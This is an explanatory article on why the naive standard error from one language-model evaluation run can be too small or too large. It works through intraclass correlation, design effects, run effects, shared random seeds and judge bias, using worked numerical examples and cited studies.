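# Why the Standard Error from One Evaluation Run Can Be Too Small

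## The standard error of an evaluation score and what it assumes

A language model evaluation tests how well a model performs some kind of task. The evaluator gives the model a set of questions, grades each output and averages the grades into a single score. The questions may be school mathematics, programming problems or requests that a safe model should refuse. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, includes questions on who discovered the first virus and on the inverse of the function 4 − 5x (both examples are from Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations*, 2024). In the simplest grading scheme, a correct output earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, so the average is the share of correct outputs, or accuracy.

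An evaluation score depends partly on chance because of how a language model generates text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and a program called the sampler uses a random number to pick one and add it to the text. The same model may therefore answer a question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another. The choice of questions also adds chance, since the model might have scored higher or lower on a different set of similar questions.

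A score therefore needs an error bar. The usual one comes from a single *run*, one complete execution of the evaluation under one setup. Each scored output in the run is a *sample*. The evaluator measures how much the samples differ and infers how much the score would vary if the run were repeated. This inference is sound only under certain conditions, and the algebra shows where they enter.

### From the spread of the samples to the spread of the score

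Let y₁, …, yₙ be the scores of the n samples in a run, and ȳ their mean. The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its own mean. For the mean of n samples it equals

Var(ȳ) = (1/n²) × [ Σ Var(yᵢ) + Σ Cov(yᵢ, yⱼ) ]

The sum of variances has n terms, and the sum of covariances has n(n − 1), one for each ordered pair of different samples. A covariance is positive when two samples tend to be right or wrong together, and zero when neither sample carries information about the other.

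The derivation so far places no restrictions on the samples. The first assumption is that **the samples are independent, which makes every covariance zero.** With 1,000 samples, this removes 999,000 terms from the sum and leaves 1,000. The second assumption is that all samples come from one distribution, so each has the same variance σ². The remaining sum is nσ², and Var(ȳ) = σ²/n.

The evaluator does not know σ, so they estimate it with the sample standard deviation s, where s² = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²/(n − 1). This gives the standard error of the mean, s/√n. Writers on evaluation often call it the *naive* standard error when they contrast it with versions that allow for covariance. When every score is 0 or 1, it simplifies to √(ȳ(1 − ȳ)/n), apart from a negligible difference between n and n − 1.

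The formula gives a number even when the covariances it omits are not zero. *Error bars*, University of Edinburgh course notes on machine learning, therefore tells students to ask some questions before taking such an error bar seriously, starting with whether the test cases are independent.

### The 95% interval and its coverage

To get from a standard error to an interval, evaluators use the central limit theorem. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, state it for independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) variables with finite variance. As n grows, the distribution of their mean approaches a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on the true mean and with variance σ²/n. The individual scores need not be bell-shaped, which is fortunate, because zeros and ones are about as far from a bell curve as data can get. A normal variable lies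 within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre 95% of the time, so the usual 95% interval is

ȳ ± 1.96 × s/√n

If a run has 1,000 samples and 600 are correct, the score is 60% and s is √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.490. Dividing s by √1,000, about 31.6, gives a standard error of 0.0155, or 1.55 percentage points. The interval extends 3.04 points to each side, from about 57% to 63%. At the same accuracy, halving the interval's width takes 4,000 samples, and narrowing it to plus or minus one point takes about 9,200.

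The "95%" describes the procedure that produced the interval. Suppose the evaluator repeated the experiment many times, with fresh samples and a fresh interval each time. The share of those intervals that contain the true value is the *coverage*, and for a 95% interval it should be 95%. Any particular interval, such as 57% to 63%, either contains the true value or does not. A procedure with 80% coverage misses once in five experiments where it should miss once in twenty, and its intervals look just as respectable on the page. (Coverage also suffers when n is small, as Bowyer and colleagues found even for i.i.d. samples, but a run of 1,000 with a score near 60% is well clear of that trouble.)

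### Two conditions that can fail separately

People usually say "i.i.d." in one breath, but independence and identical distribution are different properties, and a run can have either without the other.

A faulty setup might send one question to a model 1,000 times and receive 1,000 copies of a single stored output. If each sample has a 60% chance of being correct, the samples are identically distributed but completely dependent. The score is either 0% or 100%, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points from run to run. The naive standard error is zero every time because the samples within a run never differ.

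Dependence in real evaluations is harder to spot. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) describes what happens when every question in a run gets the same random seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its random numbers. The sampler then uses the same random numbers for every question, so a number that favours the letter B at some step favours it on every multiple-choice question whose answer letter falls at that step. Each question keeps exactly the distribution of answers it would have had with its own seed, so the link can be detected only by comparing questions, not by studying each one separately over many runs.

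The opposite case, independent samples with different distributions, arises whenever an evaluator uses a fixed list of questions, because some questions are harder than others. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, gives the extreme example of a benchmark on which the model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. In the run of 1,000, with one sample per question, the equivalent would be 600 questions that the model always gets right and 400 that it always gets wrong. Every repeat of the run on the same list would score exactly 60%, yet the naive standard error would still be 1.55 points.

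Let pᵢ be the chance that the model answers question i correctly. For independent samples on a fixed list, the true variance of the score is Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n². The square of the naive standard error exceeds this, on average, by the variance of the pᵢ divided by n, and a variance cannot be negative. So for a fixed list of questions, unequal difficulty alone makes the error bar too large. If the error bar is too small, either the samples depend on one another or the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about something wider than the list.

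### What a repetition would redraw

For the model that always solves the same 600 of its 1,000 questions, a standard error of 1.55 points far overstates how much the score would vary if the evaluation were repeated with those questions. It is exactly right, however, as the uncertainty about the model's score on the population the questions came from. If the evaluator drew 1,000 new questions of the same kind, the model might be able to solve 580 of them, or 620. The standard deviation of that count is √(1,000 × 0.6 × 0.4), or 15.5 questions, which is 1.55 points.

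An error bar therefore has no meaning until the evaluator names a *target quantity*, which is what the score is supposed to estimate, and specifies what would be drawn again if the evaluation were repeated. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from drawing new outputs to the same questions, from data noise, which comes from drawing new questions. The two variances add up to the total variance. *New Report*, a 2026 announcement of a statistical guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the target *benchmark accuracy* when the questions stay the same and *generalized accuracy* when new ones are drawn. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test, NIST found that the standard deviation divided by √n gave needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy but valid ones for generalized accuracy.

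Researchers disagree about which target should be the default. Wang thinks that most evaluations aim to measure an underlying ability, and would reserve the fixed list for cases where the list itself matters, such as a driving test with published questions or a set of important open problems. Ye accepts the fixed list in more cases, including the comparison of two models on the same published benchmark. Practice also varies. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), on the mathematics platform MathArena, checks its intervals by simulating 1,000 re-evaluations in which the questions stay the same and only the outputs change. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, treats its 1,000 tasks as draws from a hypothetical larger population. Either target is defensible, but the evaluator has to say which one it is, because nobody can compute coverage without a definite value for the interval to contain.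 Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, first defines the target as the score over a whole pool of held-out problems, then tests how often intervals from smaller draws contain it.

A repetition can also use a different setup. Another competent evaluator might have chosen a different prompt wording or a different judge (a second model that grades the outputs). If the target is a score that does not depend on those choices, the error bar should include the variation they cause. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated this variation in two applications, one on safety ratings and one on political ideology. The naive standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the corrected error bars were roughly two to three times as long. Adding questions does not remove this variation,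 since a lenient judge is lenient on the new questions too. The wider interval is too cautious, however, for an evaluator who plans to keep the same judges. In Messing's simulations, it covered the value for a fixed panel of judges 99% to 100% of the time.

### Miller's framing and current practice

Most current advice on error bars for evaluations goes back to Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Miller, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, treats an evaluation's questions as random draws from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population" of questions. The goal is to estimate the model's average score over that population.

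Under this supposition, each sample is the result of two draws, first a question from the population and then an output to that question. Every sample comes from this same two-step process, so the samples are identically distributed even though the questions differ in difficulty. The differences in difficulty, which made the formula wrong for a fixed list, are now properly included in σ². If the questions are also drawn independently, and nothing else links the outputs, the naive standard error is correct.

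Miller writes each question's score as the model's average score on that question plus a random remainder. In one of his examples, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance of those chances is 1/12 and the average variance of the remainder is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. With 1,000 questions and one output each, the standard error is then 1.58 points for the population of questions and 1.29 points for repeated runs on the same questions. One output per question is enough to estimate the total variance, but not how much of it comes from each part.

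When there are several outputs per question, Miller advises averaging them within each question and then computing the standard error across the question averages. Pooling all the outputs as if they were independent draws gives the wrong standard error. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how far off the resulting intervals were. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems and collected five outputs per problem under each of two prompts. An interval that treated the 495 outputs under one prompt as independent was too narrow for new problems by a median factor of 2.05, and too wide for the same 99 problems by a median factor of 1.96.

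Both errors come from differences in difficulty between problems. On average, the models either passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Two outputs for the same problem may well be independent given that problem, but they are strongly correlated across problems, because an easy problem raises the chance of success for both and a hard one lowers it. Whether two samples covary thus depends partly on the quantity being estimated, and an evaluator cannot determine it from the sampler alone.

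Treating a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a larger population is an idealisation, since benchmark builders seldom sample from anything. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent public problems on a programming site, and they concede that this is a census of one window of time and not a random sample. The idealisation is reasonable for many purposes, but the resulting error bar covers the chance variation from drawing these questions rather than similar ones. It leaves out any difference between these questions and the ones a user will eventually ask.

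For independent questions, Miller recommends s/√n, printed in parentheses beneath the score along with the number of questions, and sees no need for anything more elaborate. For questions drawn in related groups, he gives a clustered formula that includes the covariances between questions in the same group. *L2-Bench* follows his recommendations, and Qiu takes them as the known starting point. They also match Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. Inspect typically reports accuracy with a standard error, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, and by default it averages repeated outputs to a question before computing either. It also has a clustered version, but the evaluator has to request it and name the label that defines the groups. Without that label, Inspect computes the standard error with every covariance between questions set to zero.

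## How correlation between samples widens the spread of a mean

The naive standard error leaves out the covariances between samples, and putting them back takes one line of algebra. Suppose all n samples in a run have the same mean μ and the same variance σ². Let r be the correlation between two samples, averaged over every pair. The n(n − 1) covariances then average rσ², so

Var(ȳ) = (1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

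The last factor is 1 when r is zero. When r is positive, the factor grows with the size of the run, because each new sample adds a covariance with every earlier sample. In a run of 1,000, an average correlation of 0.001 doubles the variance of the score, and one of 0.01 multiplies it by 11. For a score of 60%, with a naive standard error of 1.55 points, the true standard errors would be 2.2 and 5.1 points. A correlation of 0.01 is too small to notice by looking at two samples, but its effect adds up over the run's 499,500 pairs.

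### Why the naive estimate does not rise too

One might hope that s, which comes from the same correlated samples, would grow along with the true spread. It shrinks a little instead. The sum of squares behind s² can be written as

Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² = Σ(yᵢ − μ)² − n(ȳ − μ)²

The first term on the right has expected value nσ², whatever the correlation. The second has expected value n × Var(ȳ), or σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]. Subtracting leaves (n − 1)σ²(1 − r), and dividing by n − 1 gives σ²(1 − r) as the expected value of s². On average, then, the naive estimate of the score's variance is

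σ²(1 − r)/n

Positively correlated samples share some of their variation, so the score varies more between runs while the samples within a run differ less from each other. The naive standard error falls from 1.55 points at r = 0 to 1.54 at r = 0.01, while the true standard error at r = 0.01 is 5.1. At r = 1, as when one stored output is returned 1,000 times, the naive standard error is zero.

Bussi and Tribello (2018), in *Analyzing and biasing simulations with PLUMED*, a guide to software for molecular simulation, show this widening with artificial data. They drew 50,000 sets of 20 independent random numbers and averaged each set. The averages followed a bell curve with variance σ²/20, as theory predicts. They then did the same with sets of 20 values from a simulation in which each value tends to lie close to the one before. These averages were spread much more widely. A bell curve with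 variance σ², the variance of a single value, fitted them far better than one with variance σ²/20, so averaging 20 values had narrowed the spread very little. Bussi and Tribello could estimate σ² well because they used all million values together. Someone with only one set of 20 correlated values would also have had too small an s².

### A limit on what more samples can do

If r stays the same as the run grows, the variance of the score falls towards rσ² rather than zero. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent samples that would give the same variance, here n/[1 + (n − 1)r]. It stays below 1/r however large n becomes.

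*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) calculates how correlation changes the number of votes needed when people choose the better of two models' answers. If 55% of voters prefer one model, an evaluator needs 1,051 independent votes for a 90% chance of detecting the preference. With a correlation of 0.0001 between votes, the evaluator needs 1,174. With a correlation of 0.001, no number of votes is enough, because the effective sample size stays below 1,000. The calculation makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that all the votes form one correlated group. In the actual votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for such comparisons, voters rarely shared a prompt, and allowing for correlation within prompts left the standard errors almost unchanged.

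Having one model grade the same item repeatedly adds little independent information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated each item ten times, and the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings, depending on the model. Even for the model with the least correlated ratings, this effective number could never exceed 1.99, however many times it rated each item.

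### Samples in groups

Samples in a run are usually correlated only within groups, such as questions about the same passage or outputs from the same batch. The correlation between two samples from the same group is the *intraclass correlation*, written ρ.

The statistician Ronald Fisher gave the standard account of it. Fisher (1925) started from measurements of brothers and of leaves from the same tree, and described each measurement as the sum of two independent parts. One part, with variance A, is common to the whole group. The other, with variance B, is particular to the individual. Two members of a group share the first part and nothing else, so their covariance is A, and their correlation is

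ρ = A/(A + B)

The intraclass correlation is therefore the fraction of the total variance that comes from whatever the group has in common.

Now let a run consist of equal groups of m samples, with independence between groups. Each sample has m − 1 partners in its own group, so n(m − 1) of the covariances equal ρσ² and all the others are zero. The variance of the score is

Var(ȳ) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

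The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is called the *design effect* in survey statistics. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), following the survey statistician Leslie Kish, defines the design effect more generally as the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have under simple random sampling. The standard error grows by the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 1.5 makes an interval about 22% wider. The effective sample size is n divided by the design effect, so if ρ is 1, each group counts as a single observation.

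Suppose the 1,000 outputs behind the score of 60% came in 20 batches of 50, and the correlation ρ between outputs in the same batch is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45. The standard error is 1.55 × √3.45, or about 2.9 points, and the effective sample size is about 290. The 95% interval should run from about 54% to 66%, instead of the naive 57% to 63%.

Even a correlation of 0.05 between scores in the same batch means that the model's underlying accuracy varies substantially from batch to batch. If mean accuracy is 60%, the total variance of a single score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The part shared by a batch has variance 0.05 × 0.24 = 0.012, which gives a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. An underlying accuracy of 49% in one batch and 71% in another would not be unusual, since each is only one standard deviation from the mean.

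The size of the groups matters as much as the correlation. Only the number of batches changes in the table, while the 1,000 outputs, the 60% accuracy and ρ = 0.05 stay fixed. The naive column gives the square root of the average naive variance.

| Batches | Outputs per batch | Design effect | True standard error (points) | Naive standard error (points) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
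| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.45 | 1.87 | 1.55 | 690 |
| 20 | 50 | 3.45 | 2.88 | 1.55 | 290 |
| 4 | 250 | 13.45 | 5.68 | 1.54 | 74 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 50.95 | 11.06 | 1.51 | 20 |

Fisher gives an example from botany with a similarly weak correlation. A researcher took 100 seed pods from each of 60 redbud trees, and the numbers of failed ovules in two pods from the same tree had a correlation of 0.068. The design effect is 7.8, so the 6,000 pods provided about as much evidence about redbuds in general as 770 pods from separate trees would have.

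The same arithmetic applies to safety testing, where developers often produce many prompts from a few templates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates a design effect of 3.4 for groups of 25 with ρ = 0.1. This is nearly the same as in the batched example because the groups are half as large but the correlation is twice as high. A more extreme case is *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions per underlying rule. Its design effect is about 40, so its effective sample size is only about one-fortieth of its nominal size.

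Qiu compared the formula with real scores, using GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many variants of each template. The standard deviation of the score over repeated draws was 2.65 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.24 points when they came from only 10. The average width of the naive 95% interval stayed between 13.4 and 13.8 points throughout, as expected from the algebra.

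With ρ estimated from other problems, the design effect predicted that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 2.77. On the held-out problems, it grew by a factor of 3.52. The prediction was too low because the comparison draw used a large share of the available templates, which made it more precise than the textbook formula implies. Correcting for this raised the prediction to 3.49.

The formula assumes equal groups. When they are unequal, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* recommends using the average group size, which works if the sizes are similar. If ρ is the same in every group, the exact replacement for m is the sum of the squared group sizes divided by n. A single large group can dominate this sum. For example, one batch of 525 outputs and 19 batches of 25 also average 50 per batch, but their design effect is 15.3, while using the average size gives 3.45.

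The effective sample size matches only the variance of the score. If 1,000 correlated outputs have an effective sample size of 290, their share of correct answers still has a different distribution from the share among 290 independent outputs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* therefore treats putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula, which assumes independent outputs, as a rough approximation. It prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives each group its own success rate.

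### A shift common to the whole run

In the bottom row of the table all 1,000 outputs belong to one batch. An effect of this kind, a shift common to all samples of one run that changes from run to run, is a *run effect*. Let u be the shift, with mean zero and variance τ², and write each sample as

yᵢ = μ + u + eᵢ

where the eᵢ are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². (Here σ² is the variance within a run, so a single sample has variance σ² + τ² over all possible runs.) The score is ȳ = μ + u + ē, and its variance is

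Var(ȳ) = σ²/n + τ²

The first term shrinks as the run gets longer, but the second does not contain n, so the standard error cannot fall below τ.

If the run effect has a standard deviation of 2 points, the true standard error at 1,000 samples is √(1.55² + 2²), or 2.5 points, while the naive one is 1.55. At 10,000 samples, the true standard error is 2.06 points and the naive one is 0.49. At a million samples, the true one is still 2 points, but the naive one is 0.05, which is 40 times too small. Adding samples to the same run to address doubts about a score therefore makes the stated interval more misleading. A million samples from one run give no more precision than 600 independent ones, since σ²/τ² is 0.24/0.0004.

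Nothing in the run itself reveals the shift. Each sample's distance from the run's mean is

yᵢ − ȳ = (μ + u + eᵢ) − (μ + u + ē) = eᵢ − ē

and u has cancelled. The naive standard error is a function of these distances alone, so it would be the same for a shift of zero, 2 points or 20. For scores of 0 and 1 the wording needs a small change, because a shift moves the chance of a correct answer and with it the spread, √(ȳ(1 − ȳ)). That still gives nothing away. A run that scores 62% because of a lucky shift has the same spread as a run that scores 62% because the model's true accuracy is 62%.

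In Fisher's terms, variation within a class is due to B alone, and the evidence about A comes from differences between class means. With twenty labelled batches, these differences can be measured. In the batched example, the batch accuracies would have a standard deviation of about 13 points, compared with 7 if the samples were independent. A single run is one class with only one mean, so it provides no such evidence about A.

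Researchers observed this floor in machine learning before they observed it in language model evaluations. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) examined the common practice of choosing a model's training settings once and then averaging the results of several training runs. Because the runs share settings, their results are correlated, and beyond some point more runs do not make the average more precise. When only the model's random starting weights changed between runs, as was then usual, the average of up to 100 results was at best about as precise as the average of two fully independent ones. Varying everything except the settings helped much more, because it lowered the correlation.

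Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured a similar floor for scores from a judge model. The data were 350,000 judgments by nine judge models, mostly of answers from 42 systems (14 language models, each with three prompt configurations). Equal leniency towards all systems cancels out when they are compared, but a judge's bias towards one particular system remains however many questions the evaluator adds. With one judge and unlimited questions, the smallest detectable difference between two systems would still be 0.40 to 1.09 points on a scale from 0 to 5, depending on the benchmark. That is larger than the median improvement among those Anand collected from published papers, which was 0.28 points.

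The height of this floor depends on the judges and on their task. Anand's panel of nine included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one, and the judges disagreed less about particular systems once Anand left out these two and a duplicate. When judges compared two answers side by side instead of scoring each alone, the favouritism almost disappeared, with a variance about a hundredth of that between systems. (The judges then had a different fault: an answer won more often when it came first.)

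### When the naive standard error is right or too large

A failure of the i.i.d. assumption does not always make the naive standard error too small. The formula for the variance of the score also holds when r is negative, and the true variance is then below σ²/n, while the naive estimate is slightly above it. Fisher showed that the correlation across a whole group of k cannot go below −1/(k − 1). He gave the example of the four suits in a hand of cards, where more spades leave less room for the other suits and the correlation can reach −1/3. For a run of 1,000 the bound is −1/999, but even that weak a correlation reduces the variance of the score to zero.

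Drawing questions from a limited pool without replacement produces negative correlation, because each easy question drawn leaves slightly fewer easy ones in the pool. For a pool of N questions the correlation is −1/(N − 1), and the factor 1 + (n − 1)r becomes (N − n)/(N − 1). Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 questions from a pool of 1,250 to estimate the model's score on the whole pool, and the model always gives the same answer to a given question. The factor is 0.20, and the true standard error is 0.69 points instead of 1.55. If the goal is instead to estimate the score on a wider population from which the pool was randomly drawn, the correlation disappears and 1.55 is correct.

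Stratified sampling, in which the evaluator fixes how many questions come from each category, also makes the naive figure too large. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly in one subject and a 30% chance on each of 500 in another. Its expected score is 60%. The variance of the score is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7, divided by 1,000, so the standard error is 1.22 points. The naive figure is again 1.55, because s also includes the gap between the subjects. That gap would add to the uncertainty if the mix of subjects varied between repetitions, but here the evaluator holds it constant.

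Whether a grouping raises or lowers the variance thus depends on what a repeated evaluation would redraw. Qiu divided the 500 problems of MATH-500, another mathematics test, into 35 groups by subject and difficulty. When each draw used only 12 of the groups, so that the mix kept changing, the scores had a standard deviation 2.87 times that of scores from draws with a constant mix. In an intermediate case, Qiu used SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and drew five tasks from each of 8 code repositories, out of the 10 that had enough tasks. The standard deviation for a typical system was 0.96 times that of 40 tasks drawn at random, since taking 8 repositories out of 10 comes close to including every one.

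A fixed list of questions is the extreme case of stratification, in which each question is its own category. If the outputs on such a list are independent, the true variance is Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n², as in the previous section. This equals the average naive variance only if every question is equally hard, and otherwise it is smaller.

In a real run, some errors can make the naive standard error too large while others make it too small. If the test with 500 questions at 90% and 500 at 30% has a fixed question list and a run effect with a standard deviation of 0.95 points, the samples are neither independent nor identically distributed. The true standard error is √(1.22² + 0.95²), or 1.55 points, and the naive figure matches it only by coincidence.

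## How outputs in one run come to share hidden structure

A call to a language model normally starts with no record of the other calls in the run. Unless their questions have related content, two outputs can therefore covary only through something the calls share, such as a random seed, a set of examples in the prompt, a server or a nearly full disk. A shared factor that the error calculation leaves out is *hidden sampling structure*.

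A factor that outputs in a run share creates covariance between their scores only if it affects those scores and could change if the run were repeated. A prompt or judge that the evaluator will always use is therefore part of the setup, while one that the evaluator draws again for each run is a run effect.

### One stream of random numbers

A seed can link otherwise unrelated questions because of how the sampler uses its random numbers. Ali's experiments used vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. When a request has a seed, vLLM's sampler draws a separate random number E from an exponential distribution for each token in the vocabulary. It divides each token's probability p by that token's E and emits the token with the largest result, which is the one with the smallest E/p. E/p is exponential with rate p, and when several exponential variables are independent, each one's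 chance of being the smallest is proportional to its rate. The sampler therefore emits each token with probability exactly p.

The seed fixes the whole list of E's in advance, and vLLM gives every seeded request its own generator. If an evaluator sets the seed to 42 on every request, perhaps to make the run reproducible, every question uses the same list. An unusually small E for B at one step then favours B on many questions at once. This links answers across the whole run, but only weakly where the model gives one answer nearly all the probability, because hardly any draw can change those answers.

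The effect of a shared seed on the score depends on the answer key. Take 1,000 four-choice questions on which the model gives each letter a 25% chance. With a separate seed for each question, the score has a standard deviation of 1.37 percentage points. With the same seed for every question, the model gives the same letter 1,000 times. If each letter is correct on 250 questions, every run scores 25% and the standard deviation is zero. If A is correct on 400 questions and the other letters on 200 each, a run scores 40% a quarter of the time and 20% otherwise. The standard deviation is then 8.7 points, more than six times the figure for separate seeds.

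With the balanced key, the answers to two questions with the same correct letter are right or wrong together, so their covariance is positive. Two questions with different correct letters are never both answered correctly, so their covariance is negative. These covariances cancel in the total. Researchers can deliberately share seeds when comparing two models because the shared random numbers do not distort any single answer.

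### Ali's test for links between questions

Ali searched for such links by having one model answer the same questions many times. Each experiment had 30 to 100 runs (which Ali calls passes) on 100 to 500 questions. Ali recorded the results in a *correctness matrix*, with a row for each run, a column for each question, and a 1 or a 0 for a right or wrong answer. The model's knowledge is the same in every run, so it cannot make two questions come out right in some runs and wrong in others. Any link must come from the evaluation setup. Ali kept only the borderline questions, which the model answered correctly in 5% to 95% of runs.

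Checking the questions two at a time would reveal little, because with 100 runs, two unrelated questions typically have a correlation of about ±0.1 by chance. Ali therefore pooled many weak correlations by using the eigenvalues of the matrix of all pairwise correlations. If n questions all have correlation κ with each other, the largest eigenvalue of their true correlation matrix is 1 + (n − 1)κ. Such a correlation multiplies the variance of a score by the same factor.

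For independent questions, every true eigenvalue is 1, but noise from the limited number of runs spreads out the measured eigenvalues. For large matrices, the measured values extend up to (1 + √γ)², where γ is the number of questions divided by the number of runs. Because real matrices are finite, Ali also compared each one with 1,000 matrices simulated from independent answers with the same pass rates.

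In twelve experiments, covering five models and three benchmarks, every answer had its own seed. None of these experiments had an eigenvalue above the edge, and all twelve looked typical of their simulated sets. In a thirteenth experiment, all the questions in a run shared one seed. In two more, all the questions in a run came with the same five worked examples, and Ali drew a new set for each run. In these last three experiments, the largest eigenvalue was far above the largest in any simulation. The table compares them with the matching experiments that used separate seeds, all with 100 runs on MMLU.

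| Model and setup | Borderline questions | Edge for independent answers | Largest eigenvalue | Eigenvalues above the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, separate seeds | 43 | 2.74 | 2.56 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one seed per run | 41 | 2.69 | 10.00 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one set of examples per run | 93 | 3.86 | 4.77 | 2 |
| Llama-3-8B, separate seeds | 173 | 5.36 | 4.97 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B, one set of examples per run | 264 | 6.89 | 11.31 | 2 |

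With the shared seed, the proportions of A, B, C and D answers varied between runs 11.8 times as much as they would have with independent answers, compared with 1.03 times with separate seeds. Yet the variance in the number of correct borderline answers was 0.83 times that expected from independent answers. The correct letters in Ali's MMLU questions are nearly balanced, so a run that leaned towards B gained on some questions and lost on others.

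A large eigenvalue is therefore good evidence of dependence but a poor measure of how wrong the error bar is. It describes the most variable weighted combination of questions, in which some weights can be negative, whereas the score gives every question the same positive weight.

The shared examples affected the two models differently. Llama-3-8B tended to copy the examples' answer letters, so it answered C more often in runs whose examples had many C answers. Qwen2.5-7B did not, but two of its runs with an example in common agreed more on the borderline questions than two runs with none in common.

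For Llama, the effect did reach the score. The number of correct borderline answers had 1.51 times the variance that independence predicts. How much that matters can be roughly bounded. The predicted variance for 264 questions is at most 264 × 0.25, or 66, so the covariances added at most about 34. If accuracy was around 60%, the naive formula gives a variance of 120 for the number correct out of 500. For an evaluator interested in new questions and new examples, the true variance would then be at most about 154, which makes the true standard error up to 13% larger than the naive one. For the same 500 questions with new examples, the naive figure would probably still be too large, because it includes the differences in difficulty. (The bound leaves out any covariance that involves the other 236 questions.)

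The eigenvalue test's clean result for separate seeds doesn't rule out a shared factor. In Ali's simulations, when a factor gave all borderline questions a correlation of about 0.025, the test detected it every time with 173 questions but only 47% of the time with 43. With 43 questions, that correlation doubles the variance of the number correct, so the test could easily miss a doubling. But a doubling is unlikely, because the measured variance in the twelve experiments was 0.61 to 1.09 times the predicted value. The standard error of such a ratio is about 14% with 100 runs and 26% with 30, so a true ratio of 2 would have been hard to overlook.

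The test is less reliable at detecting small clusters. When Ali planted a shared factor on only nine questions, the test detected it in at most a quarter of the simulations. One such cluster barely affects a score over 500 questions, but many together could affect it noticeably, and the test might miss them all.

The models were also small, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and only one experiment shared a seed. In that experiment, outputs were at most eight tokens long, so the answer letters tended to appear at the same step. In long reasoning outputs, the final letters appear at different steps and are sampled with different random numbers. This should weaken the link between outputs, but Ali did not test it.

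### Several answers in one context

When an evaluator asks for ten solutions in one reply, or has a judge grade twenty outputs in one prompt, the answers don't come from separate calls. The model generates each answer with the earlier ones in its context, so answers that share a context form a group, separate from those generated in other contexts.

Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023), in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, compared this procedure with repeated draws from a fixed prompt. They used tasks with a known correct distribution, such as picking numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 or writing sentences from a tiny grammar. They limited each context to ten samples because the smaller models became repetitive in longer lists. Even with this limit, Alpaca-7B sometimes wrote every sentence in the same noun-verb-noun form. Outputs that repeat in this way are positively correlated, which makes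 the naive standard error too small.

The naive standard error can also be too large. In *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025), a DeepSeek model that had to produce random samples calculated how many times each outcome should appear and listed it that many times. The model wrote that it could not shuffle the list. The average of such a list varies little from one list to the next, so the naive standard error overstates that variation, as it does for a stratified sample.

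This may help explain a result in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026). When each number came from a separate call, 10 of 11 models failed to match any of the target distributions. When the models wrote many numbers in one context, the median model passed 7% of the tests and the best passed 40%. The lists matched their targets better even though their entries depended on one another. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that lists of numbers meant to follow a bell curve always began within a very small range, so an entry's distribution also depended on its position in the list.

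Similarity alone does not show that outputs are dependent. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Qwen3.5-27B was asked for random strings in separate trials, many of the strings began with the same eight characters. Independent calls will produce this repetition if the model gives that opening a high probability. The draws are then a poor source of randomness, but once the model's distribution is known, one draw does not help predict the next.

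All of these experiments used random-number or similar sampling tasks. They show that answers in one context can depend on each other in either direction, but they don't provide a correlation that an evaluator could apply to graded answers on a benchmark.

### Rounding, batches and temperature zero

Evaluators often try to remove chance by using greedy decoding, which means setting the temperature to zero so that the model always picks its most probable token. Outputs can still differ between machines, because computers round after each addition, and machines may add the same numbers in different orders, which can change the total.

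A server usually processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be deterministic for a given batch and still give the same request a different result in another batch. The difference looks random to the user, but it may come only from how many other people were using the server.

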